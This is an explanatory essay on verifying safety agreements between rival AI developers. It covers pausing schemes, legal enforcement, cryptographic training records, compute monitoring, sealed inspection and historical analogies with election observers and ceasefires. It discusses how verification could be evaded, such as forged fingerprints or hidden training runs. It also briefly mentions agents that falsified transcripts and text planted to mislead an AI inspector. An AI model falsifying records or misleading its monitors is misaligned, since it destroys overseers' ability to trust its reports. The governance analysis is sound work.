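The most detailed plan for an outside party is by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme starts with a danger that someone has found, not with an agreed date:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
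3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause among developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. The contract would include financial penalties, but they note that a developer could pay the fine and carry on. They consider the shared auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be best for society and what companies might accept.

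Under that version, A and B each authorise the auditor to test their models and to tell the other about a failure. Both promise to pause when notified and to resume only with the auditor's permission. Being able to withhold permission gives the auditor some leverage, but the developers created that leverage by agreeing to it. If A ignored the auditor, the auditor could tell B and the public, and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but it could not stop A's computers. Unless someone else can penalise violations, the auditor is closer to a well-informed witness than to a guarantor.

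The scheme could also affect A and B unequally. A's more capable model would probably fail first, and B would then have to pause over a danger that A had found. But a pause would give B a chance to catch up if the auditor cleared B's weaker models earlier. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause for that reason, particularly if each can choose its own auditor. A single auditor with the same tests for everyone would make such a tactic harder, though developers may hesitate to give one organisation so much power.

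In 2023 they thought that only ARC Evals (now METR) could do the job. They also urged the Frontier Model Forum to require its members to commit to pausing. Companies have since made much weaker promises. At Seoul each company chose its own thresholds, and under the White House accord each hires its own auditor, who cannot make anyone pause.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the scheme in a review of proposed international agreements and go further, recommending a treaty for models above a certain level of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give the auditor government backing, but governments would have to agree to it first. The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to design reliable, comprehensive tests, so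 the institutes might have to order very expensive pauses on uncertain evidence.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already punish some broken promises because it enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. Suppose A advertises that it will not train a new model until an outside test is complete, and customers choose A for that reason. If A secretly trains anyway, the FTC could argue that A deceived them.

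A private promise to B would be much harder to use, because consumers never relied on it. A statement that a company "may" pause or "should" have an auditor would also be much harder to use. A company can also change its policy fairly safely if it does so openly and stops advertising the old one. The law punishes A for misleading people about what it is doing, so A can often comply by withdrawing the promise and then training as fast as it likes.

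The FTC usually responds to a first offence by ordering the company to stop the deception, sometimes with regular outside assessments. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main shortcut to winning refunds in court. A company faces serious penalties if it then breaks the order. Facebook, for example, paid nothing in 2012 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

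Such an order could turn a vague promise into one with a real penalty and a compulsory inspector. But it would come after the first breach, probably years later, which is too slow for B if the breach gives A a decisive lead.

Alaga and Schuett suggested that the FTC might use its existing powers to enforce a pause, and cited the investigation of OpenAI it opened in 2023 over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency began a wider inquiry in 2026, which an official confirmed on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It therefore can't have been a response to the White House accord, which the companies signed on 29 September.

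So far the inquiry shows that the FTC is willing to ask frontier developers about safety. It isn't an accusation, and it doesn't establish that the agency would treat a broken promise to pause as deception. The FTC is also an awkward guarantor for A and B because it enforces competition law and could object to their agreement before either broke it.

### A test from foreign-investment reviews

A former reviewer at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States applied a stricter standard to the White House accord in an essay excerpted by Homeland Security Newswire as *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee examines foreign investments for national security risks and can approve one on condition that the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. By law, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

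The reviewer thinks the White House accord leaves all of this for others to work out. The reviewer writes that any government lawyer would strike out the words "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. More fundamentally, the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

An agreement between A and B would have to meet each part of the test:

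- To be effective, it must limit the thing that causes the danger. A ban on releasing new models would fail if the danger came from training them or using them internally.
- To be verifiable, it must use terms that an outsider can check, such as a limit on computing power. "Responsible progress" would not qualify.
- To be monitorable, it must let someone keep checking while the promise is in force, and not just on the day A and B sign.
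- To be enforceable, it must attach a consequence to a breach and give someone the power to impose it.

The committee's agreements often include both a witness and a guarantor. An outside monitor checks the company, and the government can punish it. In 2024, for example, the committee disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaching an agreement connected to its Sprint merger.

Companies accept these terms because they want the committee to approve a deal and must sign first. A and B currently have no such reason to submit to a guarantor. A government could create one by making a large contract or a supply of chips conditional on joining the agreement. That would work best on B, which needs the chips more. To persuade A, the government would have to offer or withhold something that a leader can't easily get elsewhere, such as permission to build a large data centre or to sell to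 the armed forces.

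## The case for technical proof instead of a trusted third party

Every arrangement described so far requires B to trust an outsider. Some researchers would rather rely on measurement. If A's machines produced evidence that A couldn't forge, B could check it without worrying about anyone's motives. A's greater wealth and power would also matter less, because A couldn't use them to change the result of a calculation.

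Researchers have proposed three main ways for a developer to prove it is keeping a safety agreement without relying on a trusted third party. The developer could commit to its records now and reveal them later, equipment could measure what its chips are doing, or a sealed set of computers could examine its secrets and release only an agreed answer.

### Committing to records in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to reconstruct the file from it. A hands over the fingerprint as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the file's contents without revealing them.

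While A and B wait for their safeguards to pass the test, A will still run smaller training jobs. It could prove what those jobs were as follows:

1. Before each job, A sends the witness a fingerprint of the code, the training data and the starting model.
2. During the job, A saves its records and sends a new fingerprint every hour. Each one incorporates the one before, so A can't replace an old record without breaking the chain.
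3. A month later, the witness picks some hours at random.
4. A reveals the records for those hours, and the witness checks that they match the fingerprints it already holds.
5. The witness repeats some of the training steps to see whether the recorded data really turns the earlier model into the later one.

If A rewrites a record after sending its fingerprint, step 4 exposes the change. If the record was false from the start, step 5 may expose that. The witness doesn't need to repeat much of the work. If it checks a random 1% of a job's steps, A has a 99% chance of hiding one false step but only about a 5% chance of hiding 300. For declared jobs, then, the witness could easily pass the detection threshold calculated earlier.

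With cryptographic fingerprints of the transcripts from the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR could have checked for itself that OpenAI hadn't edited them since. But the fingerprints wouldn't have exposed records that the agents had already falsified.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early version, in which chips log fingerprints during training and the developer later reveals its records inside a secure cluster of computers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a way for the developer to commit to its random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

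Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. By checking 1% of training steps, the system caught almost every change to the training data that was large enough to matter, and training took at most 19% longer. A single processor core was enough to check the resulting certificates, which supports the claim that a weak party could check a strong one.

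But frontier models are far larger, and the system is meant to make published research more trustworthy, not to enforce agreements between rivals with billions of dollars at stake. The repeat checks run on the trainer's own machines. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program that oversees its work, and A might have the money and skill to try.

A might also refuse to reveal any records, but a zero-knowledge proof would let it prove a statement about them without showing them to anyone. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a particular model produced an output, or that training steps used the data the developer had committed to. However, such proofs are expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that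 they would add about 500,000 times the cost of training.

They think checking random samples could reduce the developer's overhead to roughly 2–10%. However, they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although they say frontier developers increasingly rely on it.

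Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also identify a more basic weakness. If A produces all the fingerprints, it can invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. They therefore propose that an auditor install its own device to record the traffic between A's computers.

An even bigger problem for B is that commitments can't show that A did nothing else. A could supply perfect records of its small jobs while training a much larger model in another building.

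### Measuring computation

To rule out a secret run, an inspector has to account for all of A's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that A used its chips as it declared and checking that A has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

A would declare what its chips in a known data centre had done. Sensors in the chips, on the cables between them or on the power supply would measure how busy the chips had been. An auditor would repeat some of the declared jobs to see how much computation they needed. If the sensors measured 100 units of work and the declared jobs accounted for only 70, A would have to explain the other 30.

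A simpler approach is to make training impossible while still allowing inference (running a finished model). Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could let A serve its customers but not train. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that inference has and frontier training lacks, without revealing confidential information. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The paper's guess is that governments would need about a year to introduce such measures and that developers would need at least a year to get round them, unless AI greatly accelerated the research. That exception is a problem because accelerated research is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

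Experts disagree about how ready these methods are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues, however, expect that states could evade the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and they consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work the most readily available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon. Technical proof would therefore probably still depend on human witnesses for the next few years.

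Even perfect measurement of computation would not show whether a safeguard works. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector could prove that a model stayed under a computation limit, but someone would still need to show that the limit addressed the danger.

### Sealed inspection

A sealed computing environment could examine the content of A's work and not just the quantity. Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes one design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states. Between A and B, it would work like this:

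1. Devices on the cables into and out of A's computers make fingerprints of all the traffic. B receives only the fingerprints, while A keeps the traffic.
2. B picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. A feeds the matching data into sealed computers inside its own data centre.
4. A and B each control one of these computers. Both computers check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the work and apply the agreed tests.
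5. If the two results match, the answer goes to both developers. If the sample passes, B learns almost nothing else.

Each side needs its own computer because neither can trust the other's chips. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip without adding any parts or changing its layout. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, A and B would have to agree only on parts they can examine under a microscope, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal.

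The agreed tests might include an AI model acting as an inspector. It could read far more than a person, and A could wipe its memory afterwards. But B wouldn't trust a model that A had trained, and A might plant text in its records to mislead the inspector. METR had similar doubts about the model it used to analyse transcripts.

The sealed computers could also run the agreed safeguard test on A's secret model and release only "pass" or "fail". This would come closest to checking what A and B promised each other. It would prove that A's model passed, but not that the test was good, and it would reveal nothing about computers outside the monitored building.

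Sealed inspection is the least mature of the three methods. Cankaya thinks engineers could build the system from existing components and add it to today's data centres, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But the design is still a draft, and Cankaya wants critics to find mistakes and improve it on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

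Four other MIRI researchers bring many of these methods together in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards AI that is much better than humans at every cognitive task, because they think it could cause human extinction. They set limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

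| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Any group of connected chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Under the chapter on verification, a technical body would choose from inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and re-runs of declared computing jobs. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

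A and B could usefully copy that last rule. It gives A a strong reason to make its data centres easy to check, since A would lose the use of its chips if there were any doubt.

The draft relies heavily on people because Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. They estimate that robust on-chip monitoring devices are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be turned off.

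A limit on computation can also become outdated quickly. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days without being declared. The draft therefore also bans some research, and would enforce the ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside organisations.

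Weaker countries would have little power to check stronger ones. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and the technical body would have to give both of them all its information. Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of itself, while a country outside the council could not.

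### Whom A and B would still have to trust

Someone has to choose what to measure, and the choice can favour one side. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited computation instead. If one side has more efficient training methods, a limit on computation would let it build the better model without breaking any rule.

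Someone also has to install the equipment in A's buildings and make sure A doesn't tamper with it. Cankaya's design needs constant monitoring of the cables and everyone who enters, possibly by guards from different backgrounds who also watch one another. B would need its own trusted engineers and computers. A great power can make its own chips, but a small developer might have to buy them from a company that had invested in A.

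When a fingerprint doesn't match, someone has to decide whether the cause is cheating or something innocent, such as a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a computer's memory. B can't accept every excuse, because A could then cheat and blame the equipment, but if B treats every fault as a breach, a false alarm will soon end the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn which faults are common, then agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a verdict. But the draft leaves the details open, and A and B may well need an outsider to give the verdict.

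These designs reduce what A and B have to take on trust, but none of them removes the need for a trusted party. For example, B could repeat a witness's calculation but not an inspector's private conversation with A's staff.

A and B also don't have to wait for the more ambitious systems. They could start exchanging fingerprints of their logs now, keep the full records, and let a witness examine them later with better tools. Anyone who falsified a record would then have to get it past future checks as well as today's.

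## Whether powerless observers change behaviour: elections and peace agreements

Supporters and skeptics of witnesses disagree about whether people behave differently when watched by someone who can't punish them. Elections provide the best evidence. Observers can visit only some of a country's thousands of polling stations, so if these are chosen at random, the unvisited stations show roughly what would have happened without observers.

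### Armenia in 2003

Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, makes this comparison for Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which she first analysed in a 2007 article, *The Observer Effect in International Politics*. President Robert Kocharian was running for re-election, and his government was behind most of the fraud. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, an intergovernmental body, sent 233 observers to the first round.

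Staff gave each team of observers a list of polling stations, aiming to cover the whole country without sending two teams to the same place. The staff knew almost nothing about the stations except where they were, so Hyde treats their choices as nearly random. The teams moved from station to station all day and kept their routes secret. They could record and report what they saw but had no power to stop it.

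Kocharian won an average of 54.2% of the vote at stations that no observer visited and 48.3% at the rest, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. In the second round, two weeks later, the gap was about 2 points. Stations that observers had visited in the first round also gave him about 4 points less in the second, perhaps because local officials expected the observers to return.

The observers may have changed the course of the election. They visited about two-fifths of the polling stations, and Kocharian fell about half a percentage point short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. Hyde thinks he might have won outright without them, though he went on to win the second round.

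The choice of stations was not perfectly random. Observers reached 70% of stations in the capital but only about a quarter in the Shirak region, so the gap might partly reflect where Kocharian's opponents lived. But the gap is still 5.5 points after Hyde controls for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory that Kocharian came from. She also found that a station's first-round result did not predict whether observers visited it in the second round, as one would expect if the choice was close to random.

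Some officials cheated even while observers were there. The teams saw significant irregularities, including ballot-box stuffing, at more than a tenth of the stations they visited. CACI Analyst (2003) reported the next day that they had judged the election "fell short of international standards in several key respects". The head of the mission declined to say whether the irregularities could have affected the outcome.

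Hyde ran a similar test in Indonesia in 2004 with the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, and this time she chose the villages at random. Few people expected fraud on election day, but the observers increased the vote for the president, Megawati Sukarnoputri, who lost and left office peacefully. Hyde attributes this to polling officials following the rules more closely when an observer was there. An observer can therefore change how people behave even when they aren't cheating, and the effect may be hard to predict.

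A brief visit by a stranger with a questionnaire made a measurable difference, which is encouraging for developers A and B. An engineer at A might also hesitate to falsify a log if an inspector could arrive at any moment. But an election observer can immediately spot a broken seal on a ballot box, and anyone can recount the votes, whereas an inspector glancing at A's screens could not tell a permitted training job from a forbidden one. Rigging a national election also takes the cooperation of many minor officials, any of whom may lose their nerve, but A might need only a small team to start a secret training run.

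### Ghana and the fraud that moved

Another possible explanation for the Armenian result is that officials moved the fraud they had planned for observed stations to unobserved ones. This would make the gap between the two groups even wider without changing the total amount of fraud.

Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), designed an experiment to detect this. They studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election, because a party that wants to add false votes needs extra names on the register to avoid a suspiciously high turnout. The Electoral Commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million.

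The experiment had two stages of random choice:

1. The researchers grouped 39 constituencies into threes with similar results at the previous parliamentary election. In each group, chance picked one constituency to receive observers.
2. Within those 13 constituencies, chance picked 77 of the 276 electoral areas for visits.
3. Observers from a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups arrived unannounced. They stayed an hour or two the first time and up to a full day on later visits.
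4. The researchers compared how much the register had grown in each area since 2004. The average was about 26%.

Within the constituencies that had observers, growth was 3.5 points lower in the areas they visited. But an area's growth rose by about 2.7 points for each observed area within 5 km. Party agents were already driving supporters to registration centres in vans and buses, and they seem to have taken some supporters to the next centre instead. If the researchers had ignored neighbouring areas, they would have found no clear effect.

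Growth was also about 4.1 points lower across the constituencies that had observers, possibly because agents heard that observers were around. The evidence for this wider effect is weaker. Together, the three estimates give these differences:

| Electoral area in a constituency with observers | Growth compared with a constituency without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
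| Observed, with one observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Not observed, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

Displacement therefore cancelled only part of the effect. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. The same effect across the whole country would be about 87,000 registrations, in an election won by fewer than 50,000 votes. They warn, however, that these constituencies do not represent all of Ghana. Observers also reported that both main parties were bussing people in, so the extra names did not all belong to one side.

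Ghana is better evidence about powerless observers than Armenia, because its observers could not interfere and the authorities almost never prosecuted anyone for false registration. The parties changed their plans anyway. Ichino and Schündeln suggest that parties want both to win and to look as if they won cleanly. *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, a later study, cites several others in which observers reduced fraud. It adds violence to the methods a party may choose from, so an observed party could change its methods as well as where it uses them.

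Displacement would matter a great deal to A and B. Suppose A has two data centres, one of which has an inspector. In each period, a secret breach has a 0.4 chance of being discovered at the inspected site and a 0.1 chance at the other. If A knows where the inspector is, it will cheat at the other site, and the earlier calculation showed that a 0.1 chance is too low to keep either developer honest. If the inspector picks a site at random each period and A can't find out which, the chance is 0.25 at either site, which is just enough to keep two equal developers honest. Keeping the schedule secret could therefore make the same inspector much more effective.

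A can't move a large training run as easily as a party can move a busload of voters, although it might rent chips abroad. It could more easily switch to something the inspector doesn't measure, such as finding better training methods. Ichino and Schündeln could see where the extra names went because every area keeps a register, but no comparable list exists of all the ways to make a model more capable.

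### Why leaders who cheat invite observers

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to observe an election, and both refused. By 2006, according to Hyde, international observers were monitoring more than 80% of national elections. The hosts included Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milosevic of Yugoslavia, both of whom faced international condemnation for fraud.

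Hyde compares their situation to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay much for either, so the owner of a good car needs some way to prove its quality. A government that wants to hold honest elections has the same problem with foreign donors and investors. From the early 1960s, some of these governments invited observers as proof. As donors began to reward democracy more, governments that meant to cheat also invited observers to get the same rewards. Eventually donors assumed that any government that refused observers had something to hide.

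Iran refused election observers in 2009, and President Obama cited their absence as one reason nobody could say what had happened at the polls. So a leader who plans to cheat must either refuse observers, which looks like an admission of guilt, or invite them and hope to get away with it.

The invitation then conveys very little. Suppose half of all governments are honest and every honest one invites observers. If only one in five cheats does the same, a government that invites observers has an 83% chance of being honest. If nine in ten cheats do, the chance falls to 53%, which is hardly better than a guess. The observers' report is more useful. If they catch 40% of the cheats who invite them and never accuse an honest government, a clean report raises the chance to 65%. (These numbers are invented.)

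Inviting observers can reduce cheating even when the invitation is uninformative, because it brings them into elections where the government would rather not have them. In Armenia, their presence seems to have reduced Kocharian's first-round vote share by several percentage points. Hyde also links negative reports to cuts in foreign aid and to popular uprisings, though she notes that no one had yet tested these links rigorously across countries. Election observers are witnesses in the sense used here, but they often report to donors who have leverage.

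Outsiders learned something about Anthropic when it promised to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, because other developers had not yet made that promise. Once every frontier developer has evaluators, a developer will learn more about a rival from what the rival's evaluators can see and publish than from their presence. A developer that refused evaluators would then reveal more about itself than one that accepted them.

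But election observation took decades to become normal, and it spread because donors rewarded governments for it. An AI developer that admits a witness can expect some goodwill from recruits and customers, a much smaller reward than the aid a poor country might receive. A developer could also hide a training run, whereas a government can't hold a national election in secret.

### Which ceasefires last

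Ceasefires are harder to study than elections because nobody assigns observers to them at random. Walter's research on civil wars raised the possibility that guarantors choose the easier cases. In *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna studies wars between states and finds instead that states usually put more effort into peace-building where peace is hardest to keep. Simply comparing ceasefires with and without outside help would therefore make that help look less useful than it is.

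To correct for this, Fortna estimated the risk that war would resume at any given time while peace still held, controlling for factors such as how decisively one side had won, how deadly the war had been and how evenly matched the two sides were. Stronger agreements still led to longer peace. Demilitarised zones, joint commissions to settle disputes, peacekeepers and explicit outside guarantees all seemed to help.

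The correction covers only the difficulties that Fortna could measure. She underestimates the benefit of strong agreements if governments also respond to warning signs that aren't in her data, and overestimates it if they quietly avoid hopeless cases.

Most of these mechanisms do not isolate the effect of a powerless observer, since peacekeepers may carry weapons and guarantors may promise to use force. Fortna's later book on civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), comes closer to isolating it. She found that missions relying on the consent of both sides did about as well as missions with a mandate to use force. But even a lightly armed mission usually brings aid money and the attention of the UN Security Council, so its success does not show that watching alone is enough to keep the peace.

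A and B could copy two of the mechanisms without a powerful third party. A demilitarised zone keeps armies apart, so an attacker has to cross open ground, which gives the other side some warning. Similarly, A and B could each switch off and seal some of their chips, so that preparing a forbidden run would take longer and be easier to notice. They could also set up a joint commission to investigate suspicious events before either side reacted.

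The comparison does not hold for deciding what counts as a violation. A tank on the wrong side of an agreed line is a breach whatever its commander intended, but A and B would have to decide whether an experiment was safety research or an attempt to build a better model, and it could easily be both.

### The IRA's weapons

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. After the 1998 peace agreement, unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, were reluctant to share power with the IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, while the IRA kept its weapons. The British and Irish governments had already set up an international commission, chaired by the retired Canadian general John de Chastelain, to oversee disarmament.

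In October 2003 de Chastelain watched the IRA destroy a batch of weapons. The IRA had insisted on confidentiality, so he could not tell the public how many there were. David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, decided this was not enough, and a deal to restore the shared government collapsed that day. The following year Ian Paisley, whose more hardline party had overtaken Trimble's, demanded photographs. The IRA refused, and another deal failed.

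In July 2005 the IRA ended its armed campaign and agreed to let in two more witnesses, a Protestant and a Catholic. Harold Good was a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid was a priest who had helped to start the peace talks. That September they and the commission watched the IRA put its remaining weapons out of use.

The commission inventoried the weapons and compared the inventory with British and Irish intelligence estimates of what the IRA owned. The two were consistent, so it concluded that this was the whole arsenal. The clergymen could confirm that the weapons were destroyed, but they had no independent way to know whether the IRA had hidden others elsewhere. The public got the word of the commission and the clergymen, without photographs or an inventory.

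The British and Irish governments accepted the testimony, but Paisley did not. He complained about the missing evidence and objected that the IRA had approved the clergymen. Good was in principle a persuasive witness, since a Protestant minister had little reason to cover for the IRA, but Paisley cared more about the IRA's approval of him. A few weeks later, Reid damaged his standing with unionists by comparing their past treatment of Catholics to the Nazis' treatment of Jews, for which he apologised.

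In early 2006, a separate monitoring body passed on reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. De Chastelain's commission consulted the police on both sides of the Irish border, heard conflicting assessments, and stood by its conclusion that the IRA had given up its whole arsenal. That conclusion had always depended on intelligence estimates as well as on what the commission saw.

Paisley entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007. By then the IRA had kept to its ceasefire for almost two more years, the monitoring body had reported that the group was dismantling its military structures, and Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police. The clergymen's word was not enough to persuade him, but it is hard to imagine him sharing power if the IRA had refused to disarm. The witnesses probably made the IRA's disarmament somewhat more credible, slowly and together with other evidence.

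A and B could use the same arrangement to protect trade secrets. A witness might see everything at A and publish only a conclusion. B would have no evidence to examine, so it would judge the conclusion by who had chosen the witness, as Paisley did.

The IRA could not reuse a destroyed rifle, and intelligence agencies had a rough idea of how many rifles it had. If an AI developer deletes a model in front of a witness, it may have another copy. If it promises to abandon a training method, its engineers will still remember how the method works.

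### Colombia's guarantors and its scorekeepers

In November 2016 the Colombian government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, signed an agreement to end a war of more than fifty years. It named Norway and Cuba as guarantors. Their diplomats had sat in on the negotiations since 2012 and often helped to break deadlocks. After the signing, they supported a joint commission where the two sides discussed how to carry out the agreement. But the agreement gave them no duty to punish a breach, so by the definitions used here they were witnesses. They knew much more about what each side had promised than about what was happening in distant villages.

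Other outsiders checked compliance. Unarmed United Nations observers collected the FARC's weapons and published the total, 8,994, which was far more informative than anything the public learned in Northern Ireland. Under the agreement, the Kroc Institute, a peace-research centre at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, tracked whether both sides kept their promises. Its researchers divided the agreement into 578 commitments and rated each one as not started, minimal, intermediate or complete.

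Five years after the signing, the institute rated about 30% of the commitments as complete and about 15% as not started. The FARC had disarmed within the first year. The government had completed only a few per cent of its commitments on rural reform, which were among the FARC's main reasons for signing. Some of these commitments were meant to take fifteen years, so a low completion rate did not always mean the government was violating the agreement.

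People who disagreed about the agreement could therefore cite the same reports. President Iván Duque, whose party had campaigned against it, took office in 2018, and his officials pointed to the overall progress, while their critics pointed to slower progress in the countryside. Some former guerrillas stopped believing in the agreement. The FARC's chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, announced in 2019 that he was returning to war and accused the state of betrayal.

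The outside witnesses could not protect the people who had disarmed. Assassins killed more than 400 former FARC members in the eight years after the agreement, while the United Nations recorded the deaths and repeatedly called for better protection. In 2022 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the state was failing to protect them and ordered it to do more, which none of the outside witnesses had the power to do.

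Cuba did make a sacrifice to keep a related promise. In January 2019 another guerrilla group, the ELN, bombed a police academy in Bogotá while its negotiators were in Havana for separate talks. President Duque demanded that Cuba hand over the negotiators. Cuba refused because it had signed a protocol guaranteeing them safe passage home if the talks failed, and Norway also said the protocol should be honoured. In 2021 the United States cited the refusal when it put Cuba back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Cuba's obligation under the protocol was specific, whereas the guarantors of the 2016 agreement had very few obligations.

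A and B could borrow the institute's method by dividing their agreement into separate commitments and having an outsider publish a rating for each one. Neither could then hide a missed commitment behind a general claim of progress. The ratings would work well for specific commitments, such as hiring an auditor or sealing a group of chips, but badly for vague ones, such as having adequate safeguards. A simple percentage could also mislead B, since A might complete 95% of its commitments but break the one that limits training.

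## Whether a witness protects the weaker party: garment factories and smaller AI developers

Assassins killed hundreds of Colombia's former guerrillas even though their agreement had outside witnesses. A weaker party might reasonably ask whether it gains anything from a witness.

One way a witness could protect the weaker party is by establishing the facts and telling people who matter to the stronger party. A garment worker can see a crack in a wall, but she has no engineer's report and no way to reach shoppers abroad. Developer B may suspect that developer A is training in secret, but it can't look inside A's data centres.

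The opposing argument is that the stronger party usually picks the witness, writes the terms and decides what the witness may see. The stronger party then gets a certificate to show its customers, and the weaker party's complaints become harder to believe.

The garment industry in Bangladesh gives some support to both. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but thousands of garment workers went in. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Donaghey and Reinecke report in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (2017) that auditors had checked two of its factories against an industry code shortly before the collapse. Under the usual audit system, workers took no part in inspections and the reports belonged to the corporate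 clients.

### Who witnessed the Bangladesh Accord

Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement to inspect and repair the factories that supplied the brands. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually signed.

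Four campaign groups signed as witnesses: the Worker Rights Consortium, the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Maquila Solidarity Network and the International Labor Rights Forum. They had spent years pressing for such an agreement and helped draft an earlier version. By the Clean Clothes Campaign's account, Gap contributed to that draft during 2011 but then refused to sign it. The draft never attracted the four companies it needed. A willing witness can't make a stronger party join an agreement. Much the same campaigners and ideas succeeded after Rana Plaza because the disaster had made refusal embarrassing.

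The agreement gave the witnesses no powers. Under the governance rules that the Bangladesh Accord (2013) adopted that June, they received the steering committee's full minutes, which the public did not receive, and met the unions every quarter to make recommendations. The committee had three members from the brands, three from the unions, and a non-voting chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Witnesses now attend the committee's meetings as expert observers, "albeit without decision-making power", according to the International Accord's *Governance*.

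So these witnesses openly sided with the workers. The brands could accept that because the people who judged the factories were separate:

1. The committee appointed a safety inspector who worked for no brand, union or factory. It could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing.
2. The inspector's team examined each factory and finished a written report within two weeks. Managers, worker representatives and the brands all received it.
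3. Within six weeks the inspector published the report, along with any repair plan. If workers were in immediate danger, the inspector had to tell their representatives and the unions at once.
4. The brands had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines and make sure that it could afford them.
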